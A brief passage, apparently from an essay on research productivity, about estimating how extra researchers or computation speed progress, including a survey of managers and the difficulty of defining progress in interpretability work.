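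Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments that randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computation. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. An interpretability manager could answer the same questions, but would first have to define progress.
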